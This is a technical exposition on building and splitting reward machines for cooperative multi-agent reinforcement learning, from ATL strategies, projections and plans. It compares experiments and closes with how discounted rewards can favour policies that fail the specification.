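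An "always" task has no moment of success to reward. If breaking φ also gave 0, every policy would earn 0 and the team would have nothing to learn from. The machine gives the −1 for breaking φ only once, because all rewards in the error state are 0.

For "next" and "until" tasks, the table gives the probability of completing the task the way the witness does. A team that reached the goal another way would satisfy the formula without earning the reward. For instance, if a gap in the wall let agent 1 walk to the goal right after pressing yellow, the machine would read {goal⁺} in u₁, which has no transition for that event.

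The last step is an exception because φ U ψ requires φ only before ψ becomes true. If the final joint action makes ψ true and φ false at the same time, the formula still holds, so the machine gives the reward. But the machine can be stricter than the formula, because it gives this reward only if the event is exactly the one in the witness. Suppose the last planned action has the single effect "delivered", and an agent breaks a decoration as it delivers. The event {delivered⁺, d⁺} satisfies (¬d) U delivered, but it doesn't match the planned effects, so the machine enters the error state.

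A writer can forbid such a last-moment violation in the formula itself. For a task where agents must reach a region without colliding, Hahn and colleagues write (¬c) U (g ∧ ¬c), where c means that a collision occurs and g means that an agent has reached the region.

### A comparison in the office world

Varricchione and colleagues tested the method on a single-agent task with a condition to maintain, set in the office world, a grid of 12 × 9 cells. The agent must bring coffee and mail to the office without breaking a decoration. MCMAS returned a strategy in which the agent gets the mail, then the coffee, and then goes to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues' handwritten machine accepts the two items in either order.

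| Machine | Stages before delivery | Pairs of cell and stage | Faster with |
|---|---|---|---|
| synthesised | nothing, mail, both | 324 | plain Q-learning |
| handwritten | nothing, coffee, mail, both | 432 | CRM |

The agents trained for 60 episodes of 100,000 steps, with the settings from Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments. Performance was the average reward per step. With plain Q-learning, the agent converged faster with the synthesised machine. This makes sense because the agent had a quarter fewer pairs to learn about and only one order to consider.

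With CRM, which updates the estimates for every machine state after each real step, the agent converged faster using the handwritten machine than the synthesised one. Varricchione and colleagues believe this is because CRM generates four experiences per step with the handwritten machine and only three with the synthesised one.

The number of experiences can't fully explain this, because each stage gets one update per step with either machine. A likelier reason is that CRM removes the main disadvantage of a more permissive machine. The fourth stage gives the agent a second way to finish, and it requires extra computation but no extra steps in the environment.

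Fixing the order could also make the final policy worse. Varricchione and colleagues mention this possibility, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure it.

A witness that included every successful strategy would produce exactly the handwritten machine. According to the 2023 paper, MCMAS can already generate such witnesses, so this is an easy improvement for a single agent, but it is harder for a team because the members have to agree on which strategy to follow. Suppose that in one strategy agent 1 fetches the coffee and agent 2 the mail, while in another they swap. If each agent follows a different strategy, both may go for the coffee and leave the mail. The agents would need to communicate or coordinate in some other way, which Varricchione and colleagues leave to future work.

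### The cost of finding a strategy

The largest test used the Rendezvous task, in which agents on a 10 × 10 grid meet at one location and then each go to their own goal. With 25 agents, MCMAS took 23 hours to generate the witness. Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that this step can be a bottleneck.

With *a* actions, *s* states and *k* agents, there can be up to *a*^(*s*·*k*) strategies. For the buttons game, this bound is 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, although restrictions on what each agent can do reduce the number to 32. If each of 25 agents had two yes-or-no choices, there would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. MCMAS can stop early if it finds a successful strategy, but it has to try all of them to conclude that none exists.

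Finding a strategy takes this much computation mostly because the agents have limited observation. If every agent could observe everything, a strategy for the whole team would be a path through the game structure, which an ordinary graph search could find quickly. Uniform strategies require an agent to make the same choice in every state that looks the same to it, so the program can't plan each step separately.

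In *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga describe model checking for ATL with limited observation and no memory as Δ₂ᴾ-complete to PSPACE-complete, depending on the assumptions. Problems in Δ₂ᴾ, the lower class, can be solved with a polynomial number of calls to a program that solves NP problems. A flat formula is somewhat easier to check. It contains only one coalition, so the model checker has to guess only one strategy, which it can then check quickly, and the problem is therefore in NP. Even so, no known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case.

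Teams of 25 are large for this field. Varricchione and colleagues cite a survey in which the number of cooperating agents typically doesn't exceed 10, and one benchmark with up to 23. A team also needs to generate its witness only once per task, before training. But each new task requires another search, which reduces the advantage of specifying a task in one short formula.

### What the formulas can't express

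Flat formulas don't allow temporal operators inside one another, so they can't require a team to reach a goal infinitely often (G F goal in LTL). That requirement would suit a patrol that has to keep returning to the same place. Flat formulas can express "reach the goal at least once" and "never leave the goal".

The designer also can't write sequences directly, because a formula such as F (c ∧ F o), coffee and then the office, has one "eventually" inside another. The designer has to put the order into the game structure instead, for example by adding a fact "coffee delivered" that can become true only if the agent has coffee. The formula then needs only this fact. In the buttons task, the whole sequence of yellow, green and red comes from the game structure, and the formula contains only the goal.

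The method also excludes combinations such as "reach the goal, and never break a decoration even afterwards", because they need both "always" and "eventually" under one coalition. The closest flat formula, (¬d) U goal, protects the decorations only until the team reaches the goal, which is enough if the episode ends there. The 2023 paper suggests extending the method to ATL*, a richer logic that allows such combinations.

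Finally, the team must include every agent, so there can be no opponents. ATL allows opponents, and Hahn and colleagues use it for teams that face them. They turn a flat formula directly into rewards of 0 and 1, without an abstraction or a witness, and let the agents learn by playing against each other. In one grid, a guard and another agent could stop agent 0 from reaching a region without a collision. When agents 0 and 1 worked together, the guard couldn't stop both. The game had about 650,000 states, and learning took less than ten seconds in each case.

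Their approach also shows that a flat formula doesn't need a long reward machine. Three states are enough to track φ U ψ: undecided, satisfied and broken. A coalition machine's additional states record progress along one particular strategy. They can guide learning and let each agent be given its own part of the task, but they don't make the task definition more accurate.

Agents may also have different goals. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give each agent its own LTLf formula and translate it into a DFA. Each agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if its formula is satisfied, but the reward is reversed for formulas that should rarely be true. The agents look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

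This approach needs no abstraction and allows nested formulas. One task, for example, requires two hunters to choose the stag together at some step and again at the next. But learning an equilibrium is hard. The only algorithm in the study with a convergence theorem finished only on that small game and timed out after 96 hours on the others. In another game, the best agent satisfied its formula in about 82% of test episodes, but further training of one agent at a time produced improvements totaling about 0.21, above the tolerance of 0.05.

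### Why not use an LTL tool?

Varricchione and colleagues say they could have specified tasks in part of LTL instead of ATL. For a team that includes every agent, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (true U goal) requires little more than a run that satisfies F goal. They chose ATL mainly because its models are game structures, which define what each agent can do and observe. A witness therefore also shows which high-level action each agent has to take at each step.

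Existing LTL tools have only some of the required features. Strix computes strategies from LTL formulas, and Syft computes them from LTLf formulas. Both can handle the nested formulas that the flat fragment excludes, but neither directly supports limited observation or separate actions for individual agents. A designer could use them to find a joint strategy, but that strategy might require an agent to react to something it can't observe. Varricchione and colleagues knew of one method for LTL synthesis with partial information, but no public implementation of it.

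Another model checker, MCK, supports limited observation and can produce strategies indirectly. The user checks the claim that the goal is never reached. If the claim is false, MCK returns a counterexample, which is a run that reaches the goal. This method works for "next" tasks and for reaching a goal, but not for "always" tasks or for reaching a goal while maintaining a condition.

Other ATL tools had different limitations. VITAMIN didn't generate witnesses, and when the project began in 2023, the maintained version of STV supported only one-member teams. The construction doesn't depend on MCMAS, which a faster tool could replace without changing the kind of machine produced.

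The closest alternative is a 2024 method by C. Zhu and colleagues, which also builds and splits team machines but starts from GR(1), a fragment of LTL. GR(1) and Flat Cooperative ATL can each express some tasks that the other can't. Varricchione and colleagues add that the GR(1) method is designed for discrete environments and doesn't extend easily to continuous ones.

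## Splitting a team's machine into one machine per agent

A coalition machine rewards the team as a whole, so the agents still face a joint learning problem. For the three agents in the buttons game, this can require a table of 500 million entries. Each agent could learn separately with a small table, but its environment would then change whenever a teammate's behaviour changed. Deriving a reward machine for each agent from the team's machine allows each agent to be trained alone.

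### A moving target

In independent Q-learning, the simplest form of separate learning, each agent has its own table of Q-values and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In the buttons game, agent 2 can cross the yellow wall only after agent 1 has pressed the yellow button. Suppose agent 1 still moves at random, so the wall is down only 5% of the time when agent 2 reaches it. Agent 2 learns that walking to the wall is almost worthless. Later, agent 1 learns to go straight to the button, and the wall is down 95% of the time. Agent 2's estimates are now too low, and agent 1 formed its estimates while agent 2 was avoiding the wall.

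From agent 2's point of view, the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) have changed during training, which is called non-stationarity. Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies because it assumes fixed probabilities. A central learner that chooses every agent's action avoids the problem but needs the joint table, which Neary and colleagues put at about two billion numbers for their handwritten machine and three agents.

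### Projecting the team machine

*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead gives each agent a simplified copy of the team machine containing only the events that concern that agent. The designer first chooses a set of events Σᵢ for each agent i, and every event must be in at least one agent's set.

The handwritten team machine for the buttons game has eight states. It tracks the yellow and green buttons, whether agents 2 and 3 are each standing on the red button, whether they have pressed it together, and whether agent 1 has reached the goal. Agent 1's events are "yellow", "red" and "goal". To compute its machine, a program does the following:

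1. It merges any two states that are connected by an event agent 1 doesn't observe.
2. If an observed event now leads from one merged state to two different states, it merges those two as well, and repeats this until no such case remains.

After Agent 1 presses the yellow button, the team machine passes through five states in which the other two agents deal with the green and red buttons. Agent 1 observes none of the events between these states, so its own machine merges them into a single state. The resulting machine has four states, and Agent 1's task is to press yellow, wait for red, and go to the goal.

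A merged state counts as finished if it contains a finished state of the team machine. Agent 2 doesn't observe "goal", so the last two states of the team machine merge in its copy, and the agent receives its reward as soon as the red button is down. Agent 2's machine has five states, and agent 3's has four.

### When splitting changes the task

Some projections lose part of the task. Suppose agent 1 has to fetch coffee and agent 2 has to fetch mail afterwards. If agent 1 observes only coffee and agent 2 only mail, their machines reduce to "fetch coffee" and "fetch mail". Both agents can then complete their machines in the wrong order and get no reward from the team machine.

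To detect such cases, Neary and colleagues run the individual machines side by side, in what they call a parallel composition. An event that several agents observe can happen only if all their machines have a transition for it, and it moves all of them at once. An event that only one agent observes moves only that agent's machine. A program then checks whether the composition and the team machine are bisimilar, which means that it can pair up their states so that:

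- the two initial states form a pair;
- finished states are paired only with finished states;
- in every pair, the same events are possible on both sides, and each event leads to another pair.

In the example, "mail" is possible at the start of the composition but not at the start of the team machine, so the check fails. The designer can fix this by letting agent 2 observe "coffee". Its machine then becomes "wait for coffee, fetch mail", and the check succeeds.

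If the machines pass the check, a theorem guarantees that any sequence of events completes the team task if and only if each agent's part of the sequence completes that agent's task.

The check takes time proportional to the number of events times the total number of states in the team machine and the composition. For the buttons game, the composition has at most 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 states. With three states per agent, the composition can have up to 59,049 states for ten agents and up to about 850 billion for 25. Neary and colleagues also cite older conditions that a program can check on the team machine without building the composition.

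The check can also be too strict. If the mail room stays locked until somebody has taken the coffee, the wrong order can never occur, and the simple split does no harm. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) adds such causal knowledge to both sides of the comparison, so the team machine and the composition need to match only on sequences consistent with it.

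Bisimilarity isn't enough either, because the agents also have to recognise the events. If the designer removed "yellow" from agent 1's events, agent 2's machine would still require yellow before green, so the check would succeed. But no agent's machine would then direct it to press the yellow button, and agent 2 couldn't tell from its own position whether anyone had. To rule this out, a second condition requires the team's labelling function to split into local ones, each using only one agent's state and machine, so that an event occurs exactly when all the agents that share it report it.

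### Training each agent alone

The resulting algorithm, decentralised Q-learning with projected reward machines (DQPRM), trains each agent in the environment without its teammates, using the agent's own machine and the QRM updates described earlier. When an agent's local labelling function outputs an event shared with teammates, the algorithm simulates their agreement with a fixed probability, which was 0.3 in the experiments.

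Agent 1, for example, walks to the yellow button and waits about 3.3 steps on average until the simulated agreement arrives. Its machine then moves to the next state and, after another random delay, receives the signal that the red button is down. The agent can now practise walking to the goal, although no other agent has pressed anything. Since the probabilities of these simulated signals never change, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in a stationary environment.

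After training, the agents act together, each following its own machine and policy. Before an agent counts a shared event as having occurred, it checks with the teammates that share the event. The agents need no other communication.

This training is optimistic because simulated teammates always do their part promptly. That can mislead an agent that can either work alone or wait for a teammate. Suppose it can finish alone in 12 steps, or walk 5 steps and then wait. In training, the second option takes about 8 steps, so the agent learns to choose it, even if the real teammate needs 100 steps to arrive.

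The theory also assumes that each agent's movements depend only on its own state and action, so agents can't block one another. The coloured walls don't quite fit this assumption, because an agent that walks into the yellow wall crosses if the wall is down and stays where it is if the wall is up. A hypothetical QRM update for the stage after yellow would therefore be wrong if it used a step on which the wall stopped the agent.

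Neary and colleagues compared DQPRM with three other methods on 10 × 10 grids, with ten runs each. The other methods were the central learner, independent Q-learning, and a hierarchical version of independent Q-learning in which each agent learns both which subtask to pursue and how to carry it out. To make up for having no machine, the agents in the last two methods had extra memory of the stage reached, such as which buttons were already down.

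In Rendezvous with two agents, DQPRM learned more than ten times faster than the central learner, and the hierarchical method did slightly better than DQPRM. With ten agents, only DQPRM learned the task in the time allowed. In the buttons game, DQPRM's final policy finished about 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical method's. Neary and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical method ruled out the best policies by restricting which subtasks an agent could choose.

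### Individual machines from a strategy

Varricchione and colleagues' method builds both the coalition machine and the individual machines from the witness, the graph of the team's strategy. An individual machine has one state for each class of witness states that the agent can't tell apart, plus an error state. If the witness has a step from a state in one class to a state in another, the agent's machine has a transition between the classes, labelled with the part of the event that the agent observes.

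With the coalition machine's states u₀ to u₄, the buttons game gives these machines:

| Agent | Its classes | Events it reads, in order | Reward of 1 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {u₀}, {u₁, u₂}, {u₃}, {u₄} | yellow⁺, red⁺, goal⁺ | goal⁺ |
| 2 | {u₀}, {u₁}, {u₂}, {u₃, u₄} | yellow⁺, green⁺, red⁺ | red⁺ |
| 3 | {u₀, u₁}, {u₂}, {u₃, u₄} | green⁺, red⁺ | red⁺ |

The last column follows Neary and colleagues, who give the reward when an agent enters the class containing the final state. The 2026 paper's definition instead gives it for the observable part of the last joint action's effects. This part is empty for agents 2 and 3 because they don't observe the goal, so the definition, taken literally, would reward them for steps on which they observe no change.

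The product of the individual machines runs them side by side and gives a reward of 1 once every agent has reached its final class. In the successful run, it develops like this:

| Event | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | State in all three classes | Product's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | {u₀} | {u₀} | {u₀, u₁} | u₀ | – |
| yellow⁺ | {u₁, u₂} | {u₁} | {u₀, u₁} | u₁ | 0 |
| green⁺ | {u₁, u₂} | {u₂} | {u₂} | u₂ | 0 |
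| red⁺ | {u₃} | {u₃, u₄} | {u₃, u₄} | u₃ | 0 |
| goal⁺ | {u₄} | {u₃, u₄} | {u₃, u₄} | u₄ | 1 |

No agent always knows the team's exact stage, but on every row the three classes have exactly one state in common, the coalition machine's current state. In general, two states are indistinguishable for the whole team exactly when they are indistinguishable for every member, so the intersection of the members' classes is the team's class. This class contains a single state because the agents' combined observations always identify the state. The proof then shows by induction that after each event the members' classes still share only the coalition machine's current state, and that the product and the coalition machine give the same reward at every step.

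The designer therefore doesn't need to run a bisimulation check. In the coffee and mail example, agent 2 observes only mail, so a uniform strategy must have it choose the same action before and after the coffee arrives. The model checker won't return a strategy in which agent 2 waits for the coffee. If a task depends on such waiting, the model checker reports failure before anyone trains an agent.

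### Runs outside the strategy

The theorem is narrower than the one by Neary and colleagues because it covers only compatible event sequences, which are those that the chosen strategy produces in the game structure. In the buttons game, the only such sequence is yellow⁺, green⁺, red⁺, goal⁺. Real runs also contain many steps on which nothing changes, but these cause no problem if the machines stay in their current states.

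Other departures from the sequence can matter. Suppose the team needs coffee and mail, in either order, and each agent observes only its own item. Neither agent can wait for the other, so in the strategy they fetch both items in one joint action, with the event {coffee⁺, mail⁺}. In the real grid, agent 1 may get the coffee after 7 steps and agent 2 the mail after 12, so the label {coffee⁺} occurs first and {mail⁺} occurs later.

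Both individual machines give their rewards, and the product gives 1 at step 12. The coalition machine requires a single event containing both changes, so it wrongly gives no reward. Agents trained with the individual machines would learn the task, but an evaluation with the coalition machine would record a failure. The last stage of Rendezvous has the same problem if the strategy sends all the agents to their goals in one joint action. Evaluating the team with the product instead would avoid this problem.

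The causal version of the bisimulation check also leaves out some sequences, but only ones that can't happen. This is better justified than the product theorem's omission of sequences outside the strategy, because real agents may still produce those.

The theorem also doesn't cover differences between the environment an agent trains in and the one the team acts in. The formal definition of an agent's solo environment averages over everything its teammates might be doing, weighting every combination equally. If a teammate could stand in any of 100 cells, it blocks a narrow doorway in 1% of the combinations, but in the real team it may wait in that doorway for most of the episode.

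### From individual success to team success

Varricchione and colleagues also bound the team's chance of success. For "next" and "until" tasks, the expected total reward without discounting is the probability of completing the task. Let pᵢ be this probability for agent i's machine and p the probability for the coalition machine, all measured while the whole team follows the same joint policy. With n agents, the theorem gives

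max{0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)} ≤ p ≤ min{p₁, …, pₙ}

Neary and colleagues had already proved the same bounds for projected machines. They follow from Fréchet's inequalities, which limit the probability that several things all happen when nobody knows how they depend on one another. The team succeeds only if every agent does, so its chance can't exceed that of the least reliable agent, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, the team fails only if at least one agent fails. The chance of this is at most the sum of the individual chances of failure:

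1 − p ≤ (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)

Rearranging gives p ≥ p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1). The bound takes the maximum of this value and 0 because a probability can't be negative.

The table below gives the bounds when each agent succeeds with probability 0.95. The last column shows the team's success probability if the agents' failures were independent.

| Agents | Lower bound | Upper bound | If independent |
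|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.85 − 2 = 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 23.75 − 24 < 0, so 0 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The lower bound is exact if no two agents fail in the same run, and the upper bound is exact if all the agents always fail together. If each agent succeeds with probability 0.95, the lower bound reaches zero with 20 agents, so it provides no information for a team of 25. To guarantee that team a 50% chance of success, every agent would have to succeed with probability 0.98.

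The theorem takes the probabilities from the whole team acting together, not from solo training. In the buttons game, agent 1 can't finish unless agents 2 and 3 press the red button, so p₁ already reflects most of their failures. Anyone who can measure p₁ could measure the team's success directly. Solo tests would be more useful, but they justify the same calculation only if each agent fails no more often when real teammates, with their real delays, replace the simulated signals.

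Varricchione and colleagues write that their theorem and the earlier one show that agents are equally likely to succeed whether they train individually or together. Alechina and Logan make a similar claim in their lecture. This claim goes beyond the theorem, which compares the rewards from different machines under one fixed joint policy, not the policies that the two kinds of training produce.

The bounds also depend on the product theorem, so they can fail outside the chosen strategy. For example, when the coffee and the mail arrive at different steps, both individual probabilities can be 1 while the coalition machine never gives a reward. The lower bound would then be 1 even though the true value is 0.

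For "always" tasks, the paper gives similar bounds on the probability of failure. If fᵢ is agent i's probability of failure and f the team's, then

max{f₁, …, fₙ} ≤ f ≤ min{1, f₁ + … + fₙ}

These bounds are looser than necessary. The construction assumes that every agent can observe when the condition breaks, so all the machines fail on the same step. Each fᵢ therefore equals f under a shared joint policy.

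### Buttons and Rendezvous

To test the synthesised machines, Varricchione and colleagues trained agents with DQPRM and compared the results with those for the handwritten machines. They ran each task ten times, with 250,000 training steps for the buttons game and 150,000 for Rendezvous. Every 1,000 steps, they tested the team together and recorded how many steps it needed, up to a limit of 1,000.

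In the buttons game and in Rendezvous with ten agents, the synthesised machines did about as well as the handwritten ones. Both used the same learning algorithm, so this is a fair test of whether automatic synthesis slows learning, and on these tasks it didn't. The two papers disagree about some settings. Neary and colleagues report that moves go wrong 2% of the time, while the 2026 paper reports 20%. One of these figures may be a misprint, because the 2026 experiments reused the earlier code. Either way, both kinds of machine ran under the same conditions.

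The 25-agent rendezvous experiment had no handwritten machine for comparison. The agents learned to finish in about as many steps as the team of ten, with a test limit of 2,000 steps. Each agent trains alone, so adding agents doesn't make any single agent's problem harder. The bottleneck was the 23-hour search for a strategy. The theoretical lower bound for 25 agents is zero unless each agent succeeds more than 96% of the time, so the experiment provides evidence that the theory can't.

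### WaterWorld

The third environment, WaterWorld, is a two-agent version of the continuous water world. The agents, called pursuers, try to touch three evaders, which move at constant speed. Each pursuer has 60 sensors that measure the evaders' relative position and velocity.

In the simple task, pursuer 1 must catch evader 1, then pursuer 2 must catch evader 2, and finally both must catch evader 3 at the same time. In the complex task, pursuer 1 first catches evader 1 and pursuer 2 catches evader 3, then they swap targets, and finally they catch evader 2 together.

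The agents with individual machines trained separately, using PPO with neural networks instead of Q-tables. They learned both tasks, though with more variation than in the grids. The upper and lower quartiles were each about 500 steps from the median in the simple task and about 1,000 in the complex task. Varricchione and colleagues attribute the variation to the complexity and randomness of the environment. Another possible cause is that each pursuer practised the joint catch without a real partner.

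The baseline was a pair of pursuers trained together, also with PPO, on the rewards the coalition machine would give. The pair never completed either task during training.

The comparison is fair in some respects. Both teams used the same algorithm, settings and total number of training steps. The software counts every action by every agent as a step, so the baseline's 20 million steps match the combined total for the separately trained pursuers, which had 10 million each.

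But the baseline couldn't observe the machine's state. In the complex task, the pursuers have to catch evaders 1 and 3 twice, so the evaders' positions don't show which catches have already happened, and the reward wasn't Markovian for the baseline. The baseline also had to complete the whole sequence to earn its only reward, while a separately trained pursuer had simulated help with its teammate's part.

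The separately trained team therefore had three advantages: it could observe the stage of the task, it trained against a fixed target, and it got its reward more easily. The experiment can't separate their effects. A central learner that also observed the coalition machine's state would have been a better baseline, and it would have been practical with two agents and a neural network. The result establishes that the method can work outside grids, but it is weak evidence that splitting the machine made the task learnable.

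### Splitting a GR(1) strategy

The 2024 method by C. Zhu and colleagues that starts from GR(1) formulas works in a similar way. A GR(1) formula requires the agents to achieve certain goals repeatedly if certain conditions in the environment keep recurring. GR(1) formulas can therefore describe the endless patrol, which flat ATL formulas can't.

*Decomposing Synthesized Strategies for Reactive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the approach. This version computes a strategy from the formula and splits it into one reward machine per agent. Value iteration over the strategy's structure then assigns potentials to the machine's states, so the agents also receive shaped rewards for progress. The individual machines run in synchrony while the agents learn with decentralised Q-learning.

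Their theorem states that the composition of the individual machines forward simulates the original machine. In the usual sense of the term, this means the composition can match every step of the original. This is weaker than bisimilarity, which also requires the original to match every step of the composition. Forward simulation alone would not exclude the split in the first coffee and mail example, where the two simple machines can match the team machine's only sequence, "coffee, mail", but also allow the wrong order.

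*Decomposing Temporal Equilibrium Strategy for Coordinated Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2024), from the same line of research, deals with agents that have their own goals. Zhu, Si and colleagues compute a joint strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium and split it into individual machines. They prove that the split strategies preserve the equilibrium when composed, and in their experiments distributed learning did better than centralised learning.

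### Machines from a plan with joint actions

In the tasks discussed so far, agents work mostly on their own, with occasional shared events. Trapasso and Jonsson study tasks where the main difficulty is joint actions, such as pushing a box that is too heavy for one agent. Their planning domain sets a minimum and maximum number of agents for each action. For example, pushing the box takes at least two agents, and picking up a pen takes exactly one.

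A program translates the team's planning problem into one for a single agent, and an existing planner, FMAP, finds a partial-order plan. The program then arranges the plan's actions in one valid order and gives each agent a machine with only the actions that involve that agent. A transition occurs when the facts required for the next action are true.

In their example, two agents, a pen and a box are all in room a. The pen has to go to room c and the box to room b. Agent 1's machine has three transitions:

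| Step | Facts the machine waits for | Action that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both agents and the box are in room a | the agents push the box to room b |
| 2 | agent 1 and the pen are in room a | agent 1 picks up the pen |
| 3 | agent 1 is in room c with the pen | agent 1 drops the pen |

Agent 2's part is only the push. An agent that has met its share of the conditions waits for its teammates to meet theirs, and the software then carries out the joint action. The agents only have to learn how to reach the right places. They broadcast the high-level effects of their actions to one another so that each can tell when a condition is true.

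The method requires a known planning model, joint actions with deterministic outcomes, and an environment where an agent can wait without anything happening to it. Broadcasts give each agent the information it needs, so the method doesn't deal with limited observation the way uniform strategies do. The paper also doesn't prove a counterpart to the product theorem or the team bounds.

The experiments used three grid environments with three tasks each. In the office environment, for example, two managers must unlock a private entrance together. The employees' entrance closes permanently after its first use, so all three employees must go through at the same time. The baselines were independent Q-learning and a central learner with a handwritten machine.

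| Task | Agents | Steps with individual machines | Steps with a central learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, task 1 | 2 | 600 | 21,000 |
| Office, task 2 | 2 | 900 | 65,000 |
| Office, task 3 | 5 | 215,000 | not feasible |
| Maze, tasks 1–3 | 8 | 63,000 to 1,167,000 | not feasible |
| Temple, tasks 1–3 | 10 | 461,000 to 575,000 | not feasible |

Independent Q-learning didn't solve any of the nine tasks within 1.7 million steps. The central learner needed 35 to 72 times as many steps as the new method on the two tasks it could handle, and its table became too large with five or more agents.

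These counts don't include planning time. The planner also decides which agents act together and when, and the software performs the joint actions, so the agents don't have to learn most of the coordination. Trapasso and Jonsson left out more advanced team-learning methods such as QMIX, citing earlier work in which those methods failed on similar tasks.

The planner returns a partial order, which leaves the order of some actions open, but arranging the actions in a single sequence fixes that order. In the example, agent 1 has to help with the box before it fetches the pen, even if agent 2 is far away and the pen is nearby. Trapasso and Jonsson suggest building the machines directly from the partial order, or from several different plans. They expect that computing several plans would require more computation but might produce better machines.

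## When maximising the reward means satisfying the specification

An agent that maximises its reward also does what the specification requires if three conditions hold. First, the reward machine must give its reward exactly when a run satisfies the specification. Second, the policy with the highest expected return must also have the highest satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run satisfies the specification. Third, the learning algorithm must find that policy.

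The translation from LTLf meets the first condition, because the machine and the formula give the same reward after every history. Machines built from plans or team strategies may give no reward to agents that complete the task another way, so the best policy for such a machine is guaranteed to be best for the task only under further assumptions, such as goal-adequacy. The other two conditions are harder to meet, even when the machine is perfect.

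### Fast failures and slow successes

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes the task, and γ is 0.9. A careful policy succeeds in 90% of runs, with a delay of ten steps before the reward. A hasty policy succeeds in only 50% of runs, with a delay of one step. Their expected returns are:

- careful: 0.9 · 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.31
- hasty: 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45

Q-learning therefore converges to the hasty policy. The careful policy has the higher return only if γ⁹ is above 0.5/0.9, which means γ must be at least 0.937. If the careful policy had a delay of 1,000 steps, γ would have to be at least about 0.9994.

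A designer could simply choose a γ very close to 1, but how close depends on the environment. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which the agent has two options. It can gamble, which takes it to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. Or it can enter a waiting room, from which it reaches the goal with probability ε at each step. Waiting succeeds with probability 1, however small ε is. But the return from waiting, divided by the return from gambling, is

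2γε / (1 − γ + γε)

The agent gambles whenever ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 11% for γ = 0.9 and 1% for γ = 0.99. For every γ there is some ε that makes the agent gamble, and the designer doesn't know ε in advance. Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it preserves the optimal policies even when they are the wrong ones.

A more elaborate machine doesn't help either. Alur, Bansal and colleagues, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for the task of reaching a goal. They construct an environment with fixed states, actions and labels but unknown transition probabilities. For every reward machine and every discount factor γ below 1, there are transition probabilities under which some policy maximises the machine's reward but isn't optimal for the task.

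The proof starts with an environment where action 1 leads straight to the goal and action 2 leads to a room without an exit. A correct machine must give action 1 a higher return, by some margin. The probabilities are then changed slightly, so that action 1 occasionally fails permanently and the agent in the room has a tiny chance at each step of getting out and reaching the goal. Action 2 is now the better choice, because it succeeds with probability 1. But a run that starts with action 2 will almost always look the same as before for a very long time, and discounting makes later rewards negligible, so the machine still gives action 1 a higher return.

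The argument doesn't rely on the machine having finitely many states, so it covers every discounted reward that depends on the history. With small changes, it also works for safety tasks, in which the agent has to avoid something forever.

### What three common rewards maximise

The table compares three simple rewards. T is the delay before the event named in the first column, and γᵀ counts as 0 if the event never happens.

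| Reward | Best policy without discounting | Best policy with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on success | highest probability of success | highest average of γᵀ |
| −1 on violation | lowest probability of violation | lowest average of γᵀ |
| −1 per step until success | fewest expected steps | highest average of γᵀ |

Without discounting, the expected return from a single reward of 1 on success equals the probability of satisfying the specification. However, if the agent is certain to reach the goal whenever it chooses to go, waiting one more step doesn't lower that probability. Going and waiting then both have a Q-value of 1, so an agent that always picks an action with the highest Q-value may wait forever. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 gives going a higher Q-value than waiting, because waiting delays the reward.

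A reward of −1 on violation suits tasks of the form "always φ". If the task also includes a goal, standing still in a safe place is an optimal policy, even though it never achieves the goal. With discounting, the agent also gains by delaying a violation. At γ = 0.9, a policy that always breaks a decoration after 50 steps has a return of −0.9⁵⁰, or about −0.005. A policy that breaks one after a single step with probability 0.05, and otherwise never does, has a return of −0.045, so an agent that maximises return chooses the certain violation.

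The reward of −1 per step, which Varricchione and colleagues use for machines built from plans, works well if some policy always succeeds. If every policy has some chance of never succeeding, every policy has an expected return of −∞. Limiting the length of an episode makes the returns finite, but maximising the expected return can then favour a fast policy that sometimes fails over a slower one that always succeeds. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a policy that always finishes in 100 steps has a return of −99, while one that finishes in 10 steps in 95% of runs and never finishes in the other 5% has an expected return of about −59.

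If a violation ends the episode, a reward of −1 per step can give a violation a higher total than a success. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step receives −1 in total, while one that delivers the coffee in 12 steps receives −11. With discounting, the penalties add up to −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is highest when γᵀ is highest. The penalty then ranks policies in the same order as a discounted reward of 1 on success, so it also ranks the hasty policy above the careful one.

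### Automata for runs that never end

Endless tasks such as G F a have no moment of success to reward. The usual automaton for them is a Büchi automaton, which has states and transitions like a DFA but marks some transitions as accepting. It accepts an infinite run if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For G F a, one state is enough, with an accepting loop for every label that contains a.

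The formula F G a, "from some point on, stay at a forever", is harder. No finite history shows that the agent has left a for the last time, and no deterministic Büchi automaton can express the formula. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express it by waiting in a state q₀ and guessing when to jump to a state q₁, which has an accepting loop for labels that contain a. If a label without a arrives after the jump, the run fails.

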